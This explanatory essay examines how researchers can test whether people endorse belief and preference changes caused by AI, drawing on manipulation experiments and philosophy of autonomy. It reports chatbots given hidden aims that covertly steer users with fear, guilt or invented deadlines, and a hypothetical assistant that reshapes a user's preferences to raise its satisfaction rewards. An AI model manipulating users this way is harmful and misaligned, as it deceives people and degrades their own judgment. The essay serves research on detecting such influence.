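# How to tell whether people endorse the changes AI makes to their beliefs and preferences

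## What does it mean to endorse a change that an AI made in you?

People sometimes come to believe or want something new after using AI systems for advice, information or company. A person endorses such a change if, on reflection, they approve of it or of how it came about. Researchers cannot observe endorsement directly, but they can record what people believe before and after a conversation, and ask people who have varying amounts of information what they think of the change. Anything measurable that stands in for endorsement is called an endorsement proxy.

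An invented case shows why proxies are necessary. Ruth keeps her savings in a bank account and asks a chatbot whether she should start investing. The company that runs the chatbot has instructed it to steer customers towards high-risk products without disclosing this. Before the conversation, Ruth rates the statement "high-risk investing is generally beneficial" at 37, on a scale where 0 means definitely false, 50 uncertain and 100 definitely true. Afterwards, she rates it at 52.

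Ruth's case combines parts of two experiments. Her question and a longer version of the statement come from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,035 people sought everyday advice from a chatbot that had a hidden aim in some conditions. The numbers come from the control group in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), where 250 people talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim and got no warning about it. Their agreement with the belief the chatbot was promoting started at an average of 37.48 and rose by an average of 15.30 points. These averages cover eight topics, none of them investing, and individual shifts varied widely (a standard deviation of 25 points), so Ruth illustrates the effect but isn't a typical participant.

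### What a 15-point shift leaves open

A belief shift is a person's rating after an interaction minus the rating before it. Ruth's rating rose by 15 points, from mild disbelief to slightly past "uncertain". Part of a rise like hers may not be due to influence. Smith and colleagues steered participants towards topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. This drift is probably small, though, because ratings rose by only 3.30 points in another group that talked to the same chatbot with live warnings about its tactics.

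Suppose the chatbot did cause the whole 15-point change in Ruth's rating. She could have ended up at 52 whether it told her, correctly, that diversified shares have historically outgrown savings accounts over long periods and that she had overestimated the danger, or told her that an offer closed at midnight and that clever people don't leave money in the bank.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. For some participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For others, they gave it a covert goal without those instructions. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when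 the model had instructions to use them, and 8.8% when it did not. Both versions changed beliefs more often than static information cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

Shen and colleagues addressed the same question by running automated manipulation detectors on all their conversations. Almost none of the detectors' scores correlated with the size of the belief shift. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because detectors that miss manipulation would produce the same result. When Smith and colleagues piloted a model-based classifier of manipulative tactics, its labels hardly matched those of their two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

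The usual way to sort good influence from bad is by how it works. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines AI output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to change what people believe, want or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines output as manipulative if it is likely to change the same things by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that tend to degrade the person's decision-making.

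Real conversations mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about their body. Ruth's chatbot could likewise quote accurate returns and then invent a deadline.

Philosophers also dispute the boundary. On one influential view, manipulation must be hidden, but Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what exactly has to be hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the fact that a machine produced the message. Ruth's chatbot hides its aim but makes its arguments openly. Klenk also imagines a health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of the meal they ordered. This pressure is entirely open, and whether it counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

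### The belief, the process and the action

Ruth could approve or disapprove of the belief she now holds, the process that produced it, and whatever she does as a result, though she might approve of some and not others.

She might learn about the company's instruction, be angry about it, then read up on investing for herself and conclude that she had been too cautious. She would keep the belief but reject the process. Alternatively, she might have asked the chatbot for the strongest honest case for risky investing and received one with sources. If she found a flaw in the argument a week later, she would have no complaint about how the chatbot treated her, but she would no longer want the belief. Or she might accept both the belief and the process but leave her money where it is because she needs it for a house deposit next spring.

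These judgments also differ in experiments. Before revealing the hidden aim, Smith and colleagues asked participants how ethical the chatbot was and whether they planned to act on its advice. People who had seen live warnings rated its ethics 1.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who had not, but their intention to act was only 1.0 point lower. Some of them seem to have thought badly of the chatbot but still planned to use its advice, which isn't necessarily a mistake because a dishonest adviser can still be right.

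Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions separately. In their finance task, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, talked to the model or read cards, and divided the sum again. They then chose whether to stake a small bonus on their final strategy. People who had talked to the model changed their allocations more often than people who had read cards, and more of them staked money. In the health task, which concerned fictitious food supplements, beliefs differed between the conditions, but the researchers found no significant difference in willingness to give up bonus money for a trial or to consult an adviser. A researcher who measures only beliefs or only behaviour can therefore miss a change in the other.

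A question such as "are you happy with how that conversation affected you?" does not distinguish between the three objects. If Ruth answers yes, she may mean that she likes her new view, that she felt fairly treated, or that she is glad she bought the fund.

### Satisfaction, persistence and benefit

Companies already collect data on satisfaction at enormous scale, through thumbs-up buttons and similar signals, but satisfaction is different from endorsement. Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish the two in *Constructive Alignment*, since people may later regret something that satisfied them in the moment or end up affirming something that felt burdensome.

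People can rate a conversation with an AI highly even when it may have influenced them in ways that many would want to know more about before approving. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk of weakening a person's hold on their own beliefs, values or actions. Users rated these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. This does not show that they liked the disempowering part, because the ratings apply to whole conversations and there is no record of how the same people would have rated different replies.

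Ratings also reflect things unrelated to influence. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are concentrated, and often don't press it when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question. The developers decided not to train directly on these ratings.

A lack of complaints doesn't show that people endorse a change, either. In an experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants moved their rankings of options closer to the AI's, and those whose adviser drew on personal context reported feeling more influenced. The researchers detected no accompanying change in how participants evaluated the AI. People can notice that they have been influenced without showing approval or objection.

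Persistence is also different from endorsement. If Ruth still answers 52 in six months, the influence has lasted, but she may never have learned of the company's instruction. If she has gone back to 37, she may have forgotten an argument she would accept again if she heard it. Confidence isn't a reliable sign of endorsement either. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, confidence rose by about 11 points both among people who moved a long way towards the chatbot's position and among people who were warned and mostly kept their original views.

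A person can also benefit from a change without endorsing it. Ruth's risky fund might double, but the gain wouldn't make the concealed instruction acceptable to her. Honest influence can also end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, which is present whenever someone tries to subvert a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting change is against the person's interests. Shen and colleagues gave some of their chatbots hidden prosocial aims, such as pointing people to cheaper options. If such a chatbot nudged a saver towards a low-fee account, the saver would probably gain from it but could still object to the secrecy.

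### Why beliefs and preferences differ

Whether Ruth's statement is true depends partly on how often high-risk investments lose money and what they return on average, which anyone can look up. If the chatbot misstated these facts, her new rating rests on an error, however she feels about it. But whether the investments are "beneficial" also depends on how much loss she is willing to bear for the chance of a gain. That is a preference, and two well-informed people can differ over it without either being wrong.

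Preferences can depend on beliefs about facts, however. If Ruth wants the risky fund only because she thinks it has never had a losing year, correcting that belief may remove the desire. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose that an AI system should not, on average, increase the factual error in the beliefs on which a person's preferences rest. They exclude moral disagreement from this requirement and add that judgments about what counts as a factual error can also be uncertain. Beliefs can often be checked against outside evidence, but for most preferences the only check is some form of the person's own approval. Philosophers disagree about whether approval now is enough or whether the preference must also have the right kind of history.

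That dependence on approval makes the question pressing for AI. Developers train many systems on human ratings, and a system can earn better ratings by serving people well or by changing what they rate highly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly, content, and approving of the assistant's influence, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

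### Six proxies for endorsement

Kanwal and Tran write reflective endorsement as a limit on later dissatisfaction:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) < \varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole course of events, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at some chosen end time $T$, and $\varepsilon$ is how much dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. $D_{\text{refl}}$ is large when the person, judging by those final preferences, would rather have had a readily available alternative. Someone still has to decide when to ask, how to find out what the person thinks, and which parts of the past to treat as open to revision. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices to later work. The six proxies below are different ways of making them.

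| Proxy | Who judges | When | With what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment after a debrief | The person influenced | Soon after the interaction | An account of what the AI was doing and why |
| Delayed re-evaluation | The person influenced | Days, weeks or months later | Whatever they have learned or lived through since |
| Hypothetical prior consent | The person influenced, or others like them | Before the influence, or as if before it | A description of the influence, without its effects |
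| Informed counterfactual judgment | The person as they would be if better informed; in practice, often a comparable group | After study and reflection | The relevant facts and the main arguments on each side |
| Third-party assessment | A person or model that did not undergo the influence | Usually afterwards | A transcript, and sometimes the hidden aim |
| Truth of the belief | Whoever checks the claim | Whenever evidence exists | The best available evidence, regardless of approval |

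In a debrief, researchers would tell Ruth about the company's instruction and ask what she now thinks of the advice. A delayed re-evaluation might come after a market crash or a very good year, and either could affect her answer. To test prior consent, researchers would have asked her beforehand whether she was willing to take advice from a chatbot with an undisclosed sales target. To estimate her informed judgment, they could give a group of similar savers a balanced briefing and record their ratings afterward. An outside assessor would read her transcript, and a fact-checker would look at how high-risk investors have fared, without studying Ruth at all.

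These could easily give different results, partly because they tend to assess different things. Prior consent and an outsider's reading of the transcript mostly concern the process, while the balanced briefing and the fact-check concern the belief. A debrief or a delayed interview can address the belief, the process or the action, depending on what the researcher asks. Smith and colleagues, for instance, revealed the chatbot's hidden aim, then asked participants to judge its advice again and to say again whether they planned to act on it. They did not ask participants to rate the belief again, so we can't know how many of the 15 points those participants would have chosen to keep.

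## What makes a changed belief or preference a person's own?

If Smith and colleagues had asked participants how much of the new belief they wanted to keep, some would presumably have said all of it. That answer might not show that the belief was their own, because an influence strong enough to change what people believe could also change how they judge the influence. Philosophers debated this problem long before chatbots existed, usually using brainwashing as an example. They treat it as a question about personal autonomy. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire, value or belief if it is their own, so that they govern themselves when they act on it.

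### Wanting to want something

The best-known account is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's 1982 collection *Free Will*). Frankfurt was writing about free will and moral responsibility, but tests of endorsement borrow his central idea that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or buy a fund. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. For example, a doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition if they want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand their patients, but don't want to act on it.

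Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same physical addiction, which none of them can resist. The first hates his addiction. He wants the drug but sides with his desire to refrain, so when the craving wins, it moves him against his will. The second is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt concludes that this willing addict takes the drug freely, even though he could not have stopped, because he wants to be moved by that desire. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should win. As Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control but differ in whether their actions express who they are. Finding that someone approves of a desire therefore doesn't show whether they could resist it.

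Suppose Ruth's conversation leaves her wanting to buy the risky fund. She might be pleased to have become bolder with money, or she might wish she didn't want the fund. Or she might have no opinion about her new desire until a researcher asks for one. Frankfurt thought that adults can sometimes act wantonly, by which he meant without caring which of their desires they act on. A questionnaire that offers only "approve" and "disapprove" would not show that Ruth had no opinion.

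Frankfurt set no standard for how people arrive at their second-order volitions. People can form them capriciously, and they are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. He also didn't think that each approval needs a further approval behind it, because a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, though critics doubt that this stops the regress. Watson raises a different problem in his introduction to the collection. The citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might well have the desires they want to have, and Frankfurt's account puts no condition on where their second-order attitudes came from.

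The account also works better for desires than for beliefs. Ruth could be glad to believe that risky funds pay off because she finds the thought exciting, but her excitement wouldn't be a reason to think it true. For her approval of a belief to matter, she would also have to think, on reflection, that the reasons for it are good.

### Dworkin's condition on how approval comes about

Gerald Dworkin kept Frankfurt's levels of desire and added a condition about influence. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) explains the two parts of his formula for autonomy. Authenticity requires people to identify with their desires, goals and values. Procedural independence requires that nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to them. Brainwashing and deception clearly violate procedural independence.

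The second condition can't rule out all influence, because nobody reflects using standards they invented alone. Dworkin therefore had to separate influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them, and he recognised that this was hard to do in a principled way. If the chatbot taught Ruth to read a fund's fact sheet, she would be better able to judge the advice, whereas an invented deadline would make her less able to. Accurate but one-sided statistics are harder to classify, because she would learn something true but might stop looking for other evidence.

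In a 1988 book, Dworkin shifted his focus from whether people's desires match their higher-order approval to whether people have the capacity to ask if they identify with their reasons for acting, and to change those reasons if they don't. He argued that manipulation is objectionable because it interferes with this capacity. Vice replies that a capacity someone never uses gives them no control over their life. Dworkin's shift may explain why philosophers classify him in different ways. McKenna lists the 1988 book among non-historical accounts, while *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) groups him with John Christman and Alfred Mele, who both made history central.

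### Christman's historical test

Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the fact that no one is self-made, so a theory must explain how values that came from elsewhere can still be a person's own. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes Christman's three original conditions for a desire to be a person's own. The first is that the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The second is that the lack of resistance is not explained by anything that inhibits self-reflection. The third is that the reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

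Christman later revised his test to ask how people regard an attitude in light of its history, and not simply whether they like the history. *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* describes a woman who remains devoted to a revolutionary cause only because captors once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow the cause on discovering this, her autonomy is in question. But someone else might think their upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave them.

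He gave a fuller statement in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), which Quante (2012) quotes in *Autonomous by default*. A person is autonomous with respect to a characteristic under five conditions:

1. She is competent to form effective intentions to act on it.
2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. The test supposes that she reflects on it in a sustained way, under a variety of conditions, and with an adequate description of how it developed.
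4. After that reflection, she would not be alienated from it. In other words, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
5. No distorting factor constrains the reflection.

The first two concern competence and the rest concern authenticity. Christman's examples of distorting factors include intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and an education that gives people little chance to raise questions.

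Alienation, as Christman describes it, is a strong reaction in which people feel constrained by a trait as though by an outside force and want to reject or change it. Someone with mixed feelings isn't alienated in this sense. Christman wanted a less demanding test than wholehearted approval, because few people wholeheartedly approve of everything about themselves. Quante objects that Christman wavers between alienation and "deep alienation", and that the test is too weak if only the deep kind counts. An experimenter would face the same problem when choosing a cut-off for endorsement. The endorsement rate could be far higher if everyone who doesn't want to be rid of a new belief is counted than if only people who are enthusiastic about it are.

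Christman's two versions can also give different results for the same person. In one case, Ruth discovers the company's instruction, is angry, reads up on investing and keeps her new belief. She would probably have resisted if she had known about the instruction during the conversation, so the belief she took from the chatbot fails the 1991 test. It passes the later test because she now knows where it came from and doesn't want to lose it. A debrief could ask both "Would you have objected at the time?" and "Now that you know, do you want to be rid of this?"

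Another difficulty is that the 2009 conditions apply to "basic organizing values and commitments". Ruth's general attitude to risk may qualify, but her rating of one statement about investments probably doesn't. Applying the conditions to a 15-point shift in that rating stretches them beyond their original purpose.

### Approval that someone has implanted

Mele devised several cases that pose problems for theories based only on a person's present state. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses two of them. In the first, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he had reservations about his cruelty, and he freely set out to overcome them. In the second, Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values that compete with Chuck's and implants his, leaving her memory intact. She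 wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour, which surprises her. She reflects, finds that the desire fits everything she now cares about, and kills him.

When they act, Sally and Chuck have similar values and both approve of what they want. A theory based only on their present attitudes has to treat them alike, yet many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally is not responsible for hers.

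This case concerns moral responsibility, but Mele made the same point about autonomy with a milder example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher. Her colleague Beth has wider interests until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth is then glad to work all hours. Industriousness isn't a bad value, and Beth fully approves of her new priorities, but it's hard to accept that they are as much her own as Ann's are Ann's.

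Weimer (2009) argues in *Beyond History* that Christman's test will struggle with this, even though it requires the person to know the history, because someone's reaction to the history depends on the mental structure they have now. Sally could hear all about the psychologists and, with her new ruthless values, see nothing to regret. She would then fail the test only if the implanted values counted as a distorting factor under the fifth condition. But somebody else would have to make that judgment, and it would override whatever Sally said.

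Mele looks instead at how a person came to have an attitude. On his 1995 account, as Weimer explains it, an attitude is not authentically a person's own if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life and left them practically unable to shed it. Mele adds further qualifications, and the capacities he has in mind include assessing and revising one's values.

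Bypassing alone isn't enough, since people may pick up moods and urges this way every day. Mele imagines Carl, who has resolved to give up snacks for six months. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an urge to snack about once a day. Carl can always resist, but he gives in about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating the snack depends on whether the urge came from the manipulator or arose normally. If the chatbot gave Ruth a mild, easily reversed inclination, her case is closer to Carl's than to Sally's.

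Acquiring an attitude freely isn't enough to make it a person's own either. Mele describes an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin for research and later decides the experiment is too dangerous, but can't get rid of the desire. A researcher would therefore also want to know whether people can give up a new attitude when they judge that they should.

### Does history matter?

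Frankfurt was willing to accept that people can be responsible for acting on desires that someone else gave them. A footnote in his 1971 essay argues that if one person deliberately makes another a willing addict, both may be fully responsible for the addict's drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment are each fully responsible for turning it on. Decades later, in a reply to John Martin Fischer, he maintained that a manipulator could give someone a whole new character and that this person would be responsible for acting on it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us.

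That last point is a serious challenge to historical theories. Nobody chooses their parents, first language or school, so if unchosen influence makes an attitude someone else's, hardly anyone has attitudes of their own. Baumann (2008) warns against theories of autonomy that contradict the facts of social existence, and a theory with this implication would do so.

The challenge applies to experiments too. Ruth's original rating of 37 was also shaped by something, perhaps by hearing her father talk for years about losing his savings in a crash. A researcher who treats 37 as Ruth's real opinion and 52 as the chatbot's assumes the older influence was more legitimate, although the chatbot might have given her better reasons than her father did. To avoid that assumption, an experiment could ask people to reconsider both their original opinion and their new one.

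Historical theorists can answer that they never required people to choose their influences. An ordinary upbringing, even a strict one, usually leaves a child able to question what it taught. The psychologists who changed Sally gave her no chance to resist, and they also removed the values she would have used to object. Vice adds that people can make a value their own long after someone forced it on them, if they can still reflect on it and reject it. This answer works for the extreme cases but leaves many cases in between unsettled. Schooling that punishes questions somewhat resembles what happened to Sally, and a chatbot that argues accurately and welcomes objections is more like a good teacher.

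Philosophers who agree that history matters still disagree about whether a changed value fails to be a person's own only when someone has manipulated them. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a kind woman whose values change overnight, much as Sally's did, because of a freak electromagnetic storm. If Sally's values are defective because they bypassed her reasoning, Natalie's are defective too. Other philosophers think the problem is that Sally was subjected to other people's will, in which case Natalie is merely unlucky. Gideon Yaffe defends a version of this view, arguing that a manipulator leaves the victim fewer possible lives than bad luck would, because the manipulator tracks the victim's progress and corrects any straying. De Marco and Cyr reply that Sally would be no freer if the psychologists died straight after the operation.

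The company might have told Ruth's chatbot to return to the risky fund whenever she hesitates, or the chatbot might have picked up the habit by accident in training. If bypassing is what matters, a researcher can focus on how the conversation affected her reasoning. On Yaffe's view, the researcher also needs to know what was steering the chatbot and whether it would have adjusted if she had resisted.

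### Preferences that fit the circumstances

Some preferences look suspect even though nobody implanted them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when they adjust, without the person noticing, to what the person can get. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what is available.

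Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth, truthfully, that the only investment account her bank offers has a minimum deposit she can't afford. A month later she says that investing never appealed to her. She approves of this preference, and since the chatbot was honest, learning how the preference formed might not change that. Elster thought reversibility could help distinguish adaptation from learning. If Ruth's interest returns when she hears of an account with no minimum, and disappears again when that account closes, her preference is probably an adaptation to her options. If she had tried investing and disliked it, a new account would be less likely to revive her interest.

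Feminist philosophers have raised a related objection about whole societies. Thomas Hill's 1973 example is a wife who defers to her husband in everything and is proud to do so. Vice argues that a similar wife, who has never been aware of any other way to live, lacks procedural independence. It's harder to say this of a wife who knows about the alternatives, understands how her community taught her to defer, and sincerely approves. The standards she uses to reflect come from the norms she grew up with, yet she meets Frankfurt's condition, and she may meet Christman's unless her education counts as a distorting factor.

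Natalie Stoljar and Marina Oshana, among others, conclude that formal tests of reflection are not enough. Stoljar argues that preferences resting on oppressive norms can fail to be autonomous because of their content. Oshana holds that autonomy depends on a person's actual social position, including how much power others have over them. Dworkin had deliberately avoided such requirements because he wanted his theory to allow a saint, a tyrant or a follower to be autonomous.

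The stronger requirements let theorists overrule the people they hope to protect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of oppressed groups have sometimes been classed as non-autonomous, and Quante warns that an overly demanding conception can justify paternalism. If Ruth grew up hearing that women are bad with money, she may defer to any adviser who sounds confident, and a chatbot could change her views a great deal without tricking her. This is a reason to find out whether she felt able to disagree and had anyone else to ask, but it isn't enough on its own to dismiss her opinion.

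### What a researcher would have to measure

On Frankfurt's account, researchers would measure whether Ruth approves of her view now. They would ask whether she wants to be someone who holds this view of investing and acts on it, and would let her answer "I haven't thought about it." This needs no debrief and takes little effort to collect. Self-report may still be unreliable. Wakeman, in *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, cites evidence that people lack introspective access to their mental processes. Dworkin's later view would add a test of capacity, such as whether Ruth can state the case against the fund and change her mind when she finds it convincing.

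Christman's account requires a person to approve of a changed belief or preference after learning how it came about, and his conditions are hard to meet in an experiment. Ruth needs an adequate description of the influence, and telling her that the chatbot "had a goal" isn't enough. Her reflection has to be sustained, take place in more than one setting, and be free of pressure, including pressure to please the researcher. Asking her a single question a few minutes after she learns of the influence only roughly approximates this.

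Reflection can also change the thing it is meant to assess. Christman gives the example of a person who tells their partner at breakfast that they have been reconsidering the value of the relationship. This may shake the partner even if the person has decided that they are more committed than ever. Christman thinks reflection can have a similar effect within one mind. If people lower their ratings after a debrief about the hidden aim, part of the drop might come from being asked to think again. To test this, a comparison group could reconsider the belief for just as long without hearing about the aim.

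Mele's account requires researchers to assess how the change came about, whatever the person says about it. Klenk proposes looking at why the influencer chose a particular method. On this test, influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the method wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the person. Klenk argues that this is better than asking whether the influence bypassed Ruth's reasoning. The bypassing criterion misses charm and peer pressure, which can work through a person's reasoning, and it wrongly includes ordinary trust in what other people say. Klenk's test can apply to a machine without intentions, if researchers look at what its outputs are for. A transcript may not be enough to settle this, since "you promised" can be a guilt trip or a harmless reminder. Researchers would also need the chatbot's instructions and some knowledge of what its developers trained it to achieve.

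Strictly speaking, the quality of the process is not a measure of endorsement, because Ruth's approval doesn't enter into it. It helps to decide how much weight her approval deserves. The three measures can give different results for different versions of Ruth:

| What happens to Ruth | Present approval | Approval after learning the history | Quality of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes her new belief and never hears about the instruction | Yes | Unknown | Poor |
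| She hears about it, is angry, reads up on investing and keeps the belief | Yes | Yes | Poor in the conversation, good in her own reading |
| She asks for the strongest honest case, gets it, and later dislikes her new appetite for risk | No | No | Good |
| After months of steering, she cares mainly about returns and doesn't mind that the company steered her | Yes | Yes | Poor |

The second and fourth versions of Ruth would give the same answers on a questionnaire. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how each came to hold the standards behind her answers, and whether she could still give up the belief if she found a good reason to.

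## Do people stand by a change once they learn how it was produced?

The most direct way to find out whether Ruth endorses her new view of investing is to tell her about the company's instruction and ask her again. This comes close to Christman's requirement that people judge an attitude in light of its history. It adds little work, because researchers who deceive participants in an experiment normally have to explain the deception before the participants leave, and can ask a few more questions then.

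### Asking again after the reveal

A full version of the procedure has five steps:

1. Participants rate a belief.
2. They talk to an AI that has an aim they don't know about.
3. They rate the belief again, which gives the belief shift.
4. The researchers reveal the aim, and sometimes the tactics or the false claims as well.
5. The researchers ask participants to judge the belief, the advice or the influence in light of what they now know.

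Shen and colleagues took both of their belief ratings before the full debrief, so their belief shifts describe people who didn't yet know what the chatbot was doing. The fifth step is where endorsement comes in, and researchers can ask about at least four things:

- **The belief:** "How true do you think this statement is now?"
- **The advice:** "Was the advice accurate, balanced and helpful?"
- **The action:** "Do you still plan to do what the chatbot suggested?"
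- **The influence:** "Are you glad that this conversation changed your view?" or "Was it acceptable to change it this way?"

Only the last of these includes a direct question about endorsement. The others record what people do with the new information, so researchers must infer endorsement from that behavior.

If researchers do ask about the belief again, they can work out how much of the shift survived. Call the three ratings $b_0$ (before the conversation), $b_1$ (after it) and $b_2$ (after the debrief). Then

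$$\text{share retained} = \frac{b_2 - b_0}{b_1 - b_0}$$

If Ruth goes from 37 to 52 and then falls back to 46 after hearing about the instruction, she has retained 9 of her 15 points, or 60%. This fraction is unreliable for people who barely moved, because the denominator is close to zero, so it works better for group averages. It also measures only how much of the change remains. Ruth might stay at 46 because she has weighed the arguments and still accepts them, or because she can't get rid of an impression she doesn't want.

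### Advice from a chatbot with a harmful aim

Smith and colleagues followed this procedure, except that they didn't ask about the belief again at the last step. After the conversation, 488 participants rated the belief, the chatbot and its advice, and wrote down what they thought the chatbot was trying to achieve. The researchers then told them that the chatbot had been instructed to use manipulative tactics, and what its aim had been. Participants then answered the same five questions about the advice again, on scales from 1 to 7.

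By then, beliefs had moved about 15 points without live warnings and 3 with them. The average ratings of the advice were as follows.

| The advice was... | No warnings, before reveal | No warnings, after reveal | Live warnings, before reveal | Live warnings, after reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
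| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Something I plan to act on | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

When people who had received no warnings learned that the chatbot had been working towards a harmful aim, they changed their ratings of its advice by up to a full point, and their ratings of acting on it by rather less. Their average rating for helpfulness was still 4.09, slightly above the middle of the scale. Individual ratings varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.81), so many of these people must still have thought the advice could help them.

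Some of the advice may have been worth following. The chatbot steered people towards a harmful aim, but a conversation of seven to ten messages can also contain ordinary, usable suggestions. The last question was worded "I plan to act on at least some of this advice", so people could agree with it while rejecting everything that served the hidden aim.

Even after everyone had learned what the chatbot had been doing, people who had seen no warnings during the conversation rated its advice higher on all five questions than people who had been warned. They were even more willing to act on the advice after the reveal (3.63) than the warned group had been before it (3.23). Learning about the manipulation afterwards didn't lead people to the same judgment as learning about it during the conversation.

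One explanation is that people who had already accepted the advice found it hard to discount. But the two groups also had different conversations. The warnings pointed out particular phrases and explained how each tactic might work, giving more detail than the unwarned group got from the reveal at the end. Warned participants could also argue back, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to back off when it met resistance. Some of the remaining difference may therefore come from better information or different advice.

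Smith and colleagues also asked whether learning about the hidden aim had changed people's opinion of "the agent and/or the information it provided". People who had seen warnings reported about as much change as those who had not. In their written explanations, those who had seen warnings more often said that the disclosure confirmed a suspicion, while the others more often said that it was new to them. The question doesn't separate opinions of the chatbot from opinions of its information. Someone who thought less of the chatbot but still believed what it said would answer yes, as would someone who had no complaint about the chatbot but had dropped the belief.

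Participants then judged whether the hidden aim was morally wrong, but the researchers collected those answers as exploratory data and didn't report them. The answers would be closer to a measure of endorsement than helpfulness ratings are, but they still wouldn't show whether participants endorsed the belief itself.

### A choice with money attached

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a small but real decision instead of ratings, which have no consequences for the people who give them. In the study, 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top. Others talked to a chatbot, which either listed sponsored titles first with neutral descriptions or actively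 promoted them.

When the chatbot actively tried to persuade participants, 61.2% picked a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search page. Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Depending on the condition, 30% to 39% kept the book, and those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as everyone else.

After that, the researchers explained the experiment, identified the sponsored titles and offered the same choice again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three conditions with active persuasion. On the search page it fell by 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so repeating the question can't explain much of the larger drops. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely sustained their choices even after learning how the chatbot had produced them.

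That description fits the totals, but the percentages include everyone in each condition. A 5-point drop from around 35% means that, on balance, roughly one in seven of the people who first kept their book later gave it up. In the main persuasion condition, nearly four in ten participants hadn't picked a sponsored book and so had less reason to reconsider. If everyone who changed their mind had picked a sponsored book, and people with sponsored books were at first as likely as others to keep them, the drop would represent nearly a quarter of the keepers with sponsored books, the ones the chatbot might have swayed. Most of them would still have stood by their choice, but by a smaller majority than the 5-point drop suggests.

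Another finding makes it harder to interpret the drop as withdrawn endorsement. The keep rate also fell by 5.0 points in a persuasion condition where participants knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on them. The debrief may still have been news to many of these participants, since on average they scored only 35% at identifying the promoted titles. Some may also have reacted to hearing a researcher describe the persuasion, whether or not they already knew about it.

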